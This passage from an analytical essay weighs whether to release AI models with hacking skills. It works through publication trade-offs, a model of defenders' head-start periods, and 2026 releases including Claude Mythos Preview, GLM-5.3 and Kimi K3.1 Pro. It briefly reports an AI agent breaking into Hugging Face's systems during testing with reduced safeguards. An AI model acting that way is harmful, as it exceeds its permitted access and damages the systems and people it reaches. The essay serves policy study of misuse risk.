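The students' copy was good evidence that other skilled people could make one. It was weaker evidence that fraudsters who couldn't train a model would have obtained one anyway, and the students' release allowed them to download it.

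### Four questions about publication

Shevlane and Dafoe replied in 2020 that these arguments depend on facts about software that may not hold for AI. Their framework compares how much a publication helps attackers and defenders. The table applies its four most important questions to the Larkmail flaw and to software that imitates voices, which criminals used in 2019 to pose as a chief executive on the phone.

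| Question | The Larkmail flaw | AI that imitates voices |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Possibly, by rediscovery or from the patch | Expert groups might; most fraudsters would not |
| Can they use what is published? | Easily, if it includes a finished exploit | Easily, if it includes a finished tool |
| Does a defence exist? | Yes, two lines of code | Only in part, such as calling back to check |
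| Can the defence spread? | Yes, over several months | Slowly, because people have to change their habits |

Publication mainly helps attackers with intermediate skills, since experts may not need it and complete beginners can't use it. Who belongs to this group depends on what the developer publishes. A paper mostly helps people who can write the code themselves, while weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

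To justify publishing, researchers often say that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise every laboratory can excuse its release by saying that another laboratory would soon do the same.

They tentatively concluded that publication would make security worse more often in AI than in software, mainly because AI can take a person's place in ordinary social life. People recognise one another by voice and can't easily stop doing so. Detecting fakes helps less than it seems to. The Grover team found that once a detector had filtered out the fake articles it recognised, it was worse at detecting the rest unless it was trained on new examples. Detecting fake voices might require monitoring private calls.

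Shevlane and Dafoe were too optimistic about software, because patches can take months to reach users. Their main argument also doesn't apply to an AI model that finds flaws in code, because vendors can patch many of those flaws. The dispute over such a model is mostly about who gets access to it first.

### Defenders who can't get the tools

The best argument for openness is that restrictions may hinder defenders more than serious attackers. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a website that distributes AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI later traced the attack mainly to an internal research model it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agent, but the commercial models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. It completed the analysis on its own computers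 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

A capable attacker has other ways to get what a company withholds. Commey lists stealing the weights, training a model on a hosted model's answers (distillation), buying access through an intermediary and waiting for a foreign release. The wait has been getting shorter. According to Import AI (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that recent open-weight models matched the hacking skill of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

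But the Hugging Face case doesn't show that the public needed the weights. The company recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that defenders have a vetted model in reserve. A developer could supply that model privately. Public release also helps attackers who have no other route to a comparable model, the successors of Ranum's script kiddies. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, doubts that broad access favours defenders, because an attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to cover every way in and may not trust an unreliable AI tool on an important system.

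### How long a head start has to be

A compromise is to give the model to selected defenders first and release it publicly later. According to Commey's paper, this helps only if the defenders have protection in place, not just access to the model, before the public release and before attackers get a substitute. This is close to Arora, Telang and Xu's analysis of embargoes, where rediscovery of the flaw corresponds to attackers getting a substitute, and the vendor's patch corresponds to the defenders' work.

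Let *μ* be the rate at which defenders finish, *λ* the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *t* the length of the early-access period in years. If both rates are constant, defenders take 1/*μ* years on average and attackers 1/*λ*. The chance that the defenders succeed is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*t*)).

The first part is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if both had unlimited time. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes within the period. Suppose defenders take six months on average (*μ* = 2) and attackers take just over a year (*λ* = 0.95, the rate Commey assumes). Defenders would then have a 68 per cent chance of winning with unlimited time, and the chance that at least one side finishes within six months is 77 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 52 per cent that a six-month head start works.

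The table also shows what happens if attackers are as fast as defenders, or if defenders need only a month.

| Early access | Defenders 6 months, attackers 1 year | Both 6 months | Defenders 1 month, attackers 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 7% | 7% | 36% |
| Six months | 52% | 43% | 93% |
| One year | 64% | 49% | 93% |
| No public release | 68% | 50% | 93% |

Doubling the head start from six months to a year adds 12 percentage points in the first column. With a six-month head start, getting defenders to finish in one month instead of six adds about 40 points. Funding patching may therefore improve safety more than a longer delay would.

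The formula describes one typical defender, but in practice thousands of organisations finish at different times and some never do. It treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, and it assumes that the selected defenders never leak the model and that their patches work. Constant rates also give defenders some chance of finishing on the first day, which is unrealistic for work that takes several stages, so the two-week figures are probably too high. Most importantly, nobody has measured *μ* or *λ*. The lag between closed and open-weight models is only a rough guide to *λ*, since an attacker may steal a model sooner or need months to put a new one to use.

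Even if a head start succeeds, the later release may still be unwise. Commey's wider comparison includes the benefits of access, the harm from casual misuse and the drawback of being unable to recall weights. With the assumed values, early access followed by release narrowly beats immediate release with safeguards. Across 2,048 other combinations of values, immediate release with safeguards came first in 44 per cent, early access in 31 per cent and permanent control in 18 per cent. But permanent control's share ranged from 8 to 32 per cent depending on how widely Commey let the values vary. The comparison is therefore more useful for finding out what to measure than for choosing a policy.

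Commey would end the early-access period when defenders reach agreed milestones, such as tested patches for important systems. Project Zero stopped judging vendors' progress because it led to constant arguments, and the same could happen here. A company that sells exclusive access also earns more the longer defenders take to get ready. A fixed date would avoid this conflict of interest, but a mistaken release is harder to correct than a mistaken delay because, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out, a developer can't close a model once it is open.

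### Defender-first releases in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, and gave it only to selected organisations. Nolan (2026) reports that the company thought the model could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* says the access programme would give defenders "a head start". The programme's partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

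*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's handling of the model to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. Both companies publicised a danger while withholding the model. But Anthropic's partners could use the delay to search their own code for flaws and fix them.

By 2 June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations to the project. It said the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching what the model found. In Commey's formula, finding a flaw without fixing it doesn't count as protection. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need such tools.

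A partial substitute, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, arrived sooner. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but delayed the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, while selected security partners used it in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai called the release an "open shield" for defenders and said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws. Z.ai released the weights publicly on 28 August, less than five months after the Mythos announcement.

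GLM-5.3 is a closer substitute for a closed model at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, just ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 at 83.8. On ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into attacks, it scored 54.4 against Fable 5's 78.0. As of August, attackers no longer had to wait for a model that could help them find flaws, but those who needed finished exploits still had a reason to want a closed model.

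The two-week delay gave defenders little time to patch anything, as the table suggests. Cornelißen (2026) says in *GLM-5.3* that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved. He also thinks the release helped attackers less than the headlines implied. Even the most compressed version needs 217 gigabytes of memory, he argues, and anyone who can afford that could have paid for a hosted model. But a hosted model can refuse requests, and its owner can close a user's account.

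According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after the announcement that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells access to competing models, so it benefits if customers or governments agree with him. Z.ai benefits from openness because a free model can attract users and developers, while the harm from misuse falls on other people.

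### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit the hacking capability itself. In July tests by the British and American governments, its open-weight model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed. The Decoder suggests that K3's training could explain the gap. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, as a White House adviser alleged, it would have got few examples of advanced hacking, because Anthropic blocks such requests. In that case, restrictions on a hosted model can slow the development of its substitutes.

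Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model's hacking skill had grown as a by-product of further training, which included some security material in the general data and some practice tasks involving security. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

It then compared the two versions on recent flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run instructions of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

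| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released model still solved four tasks in five and was far better than its predecessor. Somebody with enough computing power could also try to train the skill back in. This might achieve a lot, since Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score through further training alone.

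Moonshot's rule is that its open weights should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). The company says K3.1 Pro is weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open weights let more organisations check old software that nobody else examines.

The rule passes Shevlane and Dafoe's test better than the usual excuse that someone else will publish, because Moonshot could reasonably want every laboratory to follow it. Defenders would then always have about three months with a stronger hosted model before an open-weight one matched it. At the rates in the table's first column, that is enough time in about 35 per cent of cases. But the rule sets no upper limit, so the permitted level for open weights rises each time a closed model improves, even if defenders haven't finished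 dealing with the previous level.

### Misuse that no patch can stop

All these releases concerned hacking, where giving defenders a head start can do lasting good. If Larkmail's maker uses an early model to find the unchecked copy in Larkmail and customers install the patch, attackers can't exploit that flaw on those customers' servers once the model is public. The benefit is smaller for hotel locks and other products that are hard to update, and for owners who never install patches.

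For some other kinds of misuse, defenders have little to install. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of research that would help someone make a virus for which no vaccine exists. If an adequate defence would take ten years on average, *μ* is 0.1, and a year's head start works about 6 per cent of the time. The dangerous knowledge may also be of no use to defenders. For example, a centrifuge design that helps a country make a nuclear weapon doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

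Delaying release in these cases mostly postpones the harm, unless somebody uses the time to build a defence outside the model. One such defence is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which is easier to spread than most because only a limited number of companies have to adopt it. Another is for employees to check a surprising request from the chief executive by calling a number they already have, but this is harder to spread because every firm has to teach its employees to do it.

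Testing before release is also less reassuring when a mistake can't be undone. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In February 2026 Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic can still restrict or withdraw a hosted model if it later confirms the danger.

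A general-purpose model may be skilled in both hacking and biology, and releasing its weights releases both skills. Six months of patching software might make its hacking skills acceptable without making its knowledge of biology any safer. The developer would then have to remove the biological knowledge before release or keep the weights private.
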